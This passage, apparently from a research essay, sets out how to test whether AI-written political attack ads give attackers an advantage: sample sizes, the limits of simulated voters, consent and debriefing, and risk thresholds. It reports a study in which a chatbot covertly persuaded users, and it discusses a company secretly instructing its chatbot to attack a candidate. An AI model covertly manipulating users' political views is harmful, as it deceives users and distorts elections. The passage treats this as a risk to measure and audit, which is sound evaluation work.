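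A sample of 77,616 participants is large, but Hackenburg and colleagues included nearly 77,000 people in their study of AI persuasion on political issues. If each person judged messages in about four races, around 19,400 people could provide the same number of ratings, as long as an attack in one race didn't affect reactions to the next.

The study would need more people under other assumptions. The residual standard deviation of 15 points has to apply to the gap between the two ratings. If it applies to each rating instead, and the two are unrelated, the gap's standard deviation is about 21, which doubles the number of people needed. Fading would increase the number even more, since only about a third of the US chatbot effect remained after about six weeks. If a 3-point difference shrank in the same way, detecting the remaining 1 point would take nine times as many people. Velez and colleagues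 kept 81 percent of their participants to the end, and at that rate each group would have to start with about 8,700 people to finish with 7,056.

Adding participants can't make up for having too few messages. Suppose the true effects of different messages of the same kind vary with a standard deviation of 1 point. If each of the four groups reads only one message, the choice of messages adds an error with a standard deviation of 2 points, however many people take part. With 100 messages per group, that error falls to 0.2 points, and about 10,280 people per group, or about 103 per message, would be enough to detect a 1-point difference. Producing that many AI messages is easy, but paying skilled people to write hundreds of equivalents would take up a large part of the budget.

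### Simulated voters

Simulating the voters with language models is cheaper. Thousands of simulated voters could rate every message overnight, and none would drop out before the six-week survey. Akbulut and colleagues object that manipulation succeeds only if a real person changes their mind, and that tests with simulated users are only as good as the simulation.

Simulations can be misleading even about simpler things than persuasion. Before their experiment, Velez and colleagues replayed the openings of real conversations to see how often their chatbot would mention basic income. It did so in 30 percent of the test conversations when arguing for the policy and 23 percent when arguing against it. The gap was larger in live use. They also expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter the subject, but after five weeks only a third had.

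An attack advantage is especially hard to simulate because it depends on estimates for four groups. If the errors in those estimates are unrelated and each has a standard deviation of 1 point, the error in the final comparison has a standard deviation of about 2 points. Errors that affect every group equally would cancel, but if simulated voters were too forgiving of harsh attacks, the simulation would understate the backlash, and that error would remain.

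Simulations could still make the human test cheaper. Researchers could use them to remove confusing messages, check for refusals and find pairs of stories that seem equally strong. Before relying on simulated voters for anything more, researchers should test whether the simulations can predict the results of a human experiment that isn't in any model's training data. The predictions need to be right about both candidates' ratings and the difference in uplift, because a simulation could correctly rank 100 attacks by how much they hurt Reyes and still be wrong about whether AI helps attackers more than defenders.

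### Consent and debriefing

A large experiment in a real race could change the result. If 7,056 people in Reyes's county read an attack and 2% switched their votes, the experiment would have changed about 141 votes. Fictional candidates avoid this risk but can exaggerate effects. A better choice is real races in other states, or past contests that participants know little about, with some fictional races added for comparison.

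Akbulut and colleagues argue that researchers can't justify causing real harm to test whether AI can cause it. Their participants watched a video and passed a quiz about the study before leaving, which is more reliable than a page of text that people may not read. Velez and colleagues told people when they signed up that they might see persuasive information. An attack evaluation should do the same. This notice may weaken persuasion, as warnings about AI did in earlier research, so all eleven groups should get the same one.

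Explaining the experiment immediately would change the ratings in the six-week survey, but waiting would leave people misinformed if any of the claims were false. The simplest solution is to use only true claims. The messages would still be one-sided, so participants should eventually read the strongest case for each candidate they saw attacked. Some damage could remain even then, so researchers could ask for one more rating after the debriefing and provide more information if the attacked candidates were still behind.

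Researchers who run these tests should be careful about what they publish. Average effects and the evaluation method would help other researchers check the result, but a ranked list of the best attacks, with the instructions that produced them, would mostly help campaigns.

### From a test result to a risk judgment

The difference in uplift assumes that everyone reads both messages, but in an election the reply usually reaches fewer people than the attack. Suppose a human attack gains Whitlock 2 points and an AI attack gains 3. As in the earlier table, rebuttals reduce these gains to 1.0 when humans write both messages and 1.2 when AI does. If every voter reads the attack but only 30 percent read the rebuttal, the average gain is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 1.0 = 1.7 points with human messages and 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 1.2 = 2.46 points with AI messages. The attacker's benefit from AI is therefore 0.76 points,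 almost four times the 0.2 points in an experiment where everyone reads both.

Chatbot persuasion of every kind is less of a threat because its reach is limited. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that elections or voting came up in about 0.51 percent of US conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, and that users asked for a voting recommendation in only about 0.01 percent. They recommend that future evaluations measure how often persuasive content reaches people in ordinary use. An open conversation was about eleven times as effective as eight weeks of covert persuasion, so openly talking with one user in eleven would move average opinion about as much as covertly persuading all of them for eight weeks, if that many agreed to talk.

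A company that secretly told its chatbot to attack a candidate would also risk losing users. People in the covert group were somewhat more likely to see the chatbot as biased and less willing to keep using it. Outside auditors could look for such instructions by regularly asking the same questions about both candidates and comparing the answers.

Cost savings matter more in smaller races. If AI reduces the cost of writing and testing an attack from $10,000 to $1,000, a campaign that also spends $200,000 on airtime saves about 4 percent of its total. A county campaign that also spends $5,000 on online ads saves 60 percent. A small attack advantage could therefore matter most in local races, where there are few reporters to check the claims.

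Current frameworks don't cover such a result well. OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, and a 1-point shift toward attackers in hundreds of elections meets neither threshold. Companies would do better to publish the difference in uplift for each major model, along with its confidence interval, the refusal rates and the results after a rebuttal.

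If a model did favor attack, improving its rebuttals would reduce the gap. For example, the model could help an attacked candidate find the relevant public records quickly. The company could then repeat the test with the four attack-and-rebuttal groups to see whether the attacker's gain had fallen. Making the model refuse all criticism of candidates would be a poor alternative, because it would block accurate attacks as well as misleading ones, protect incumbents with bad records, and lead determined campaigns to switch to another model.
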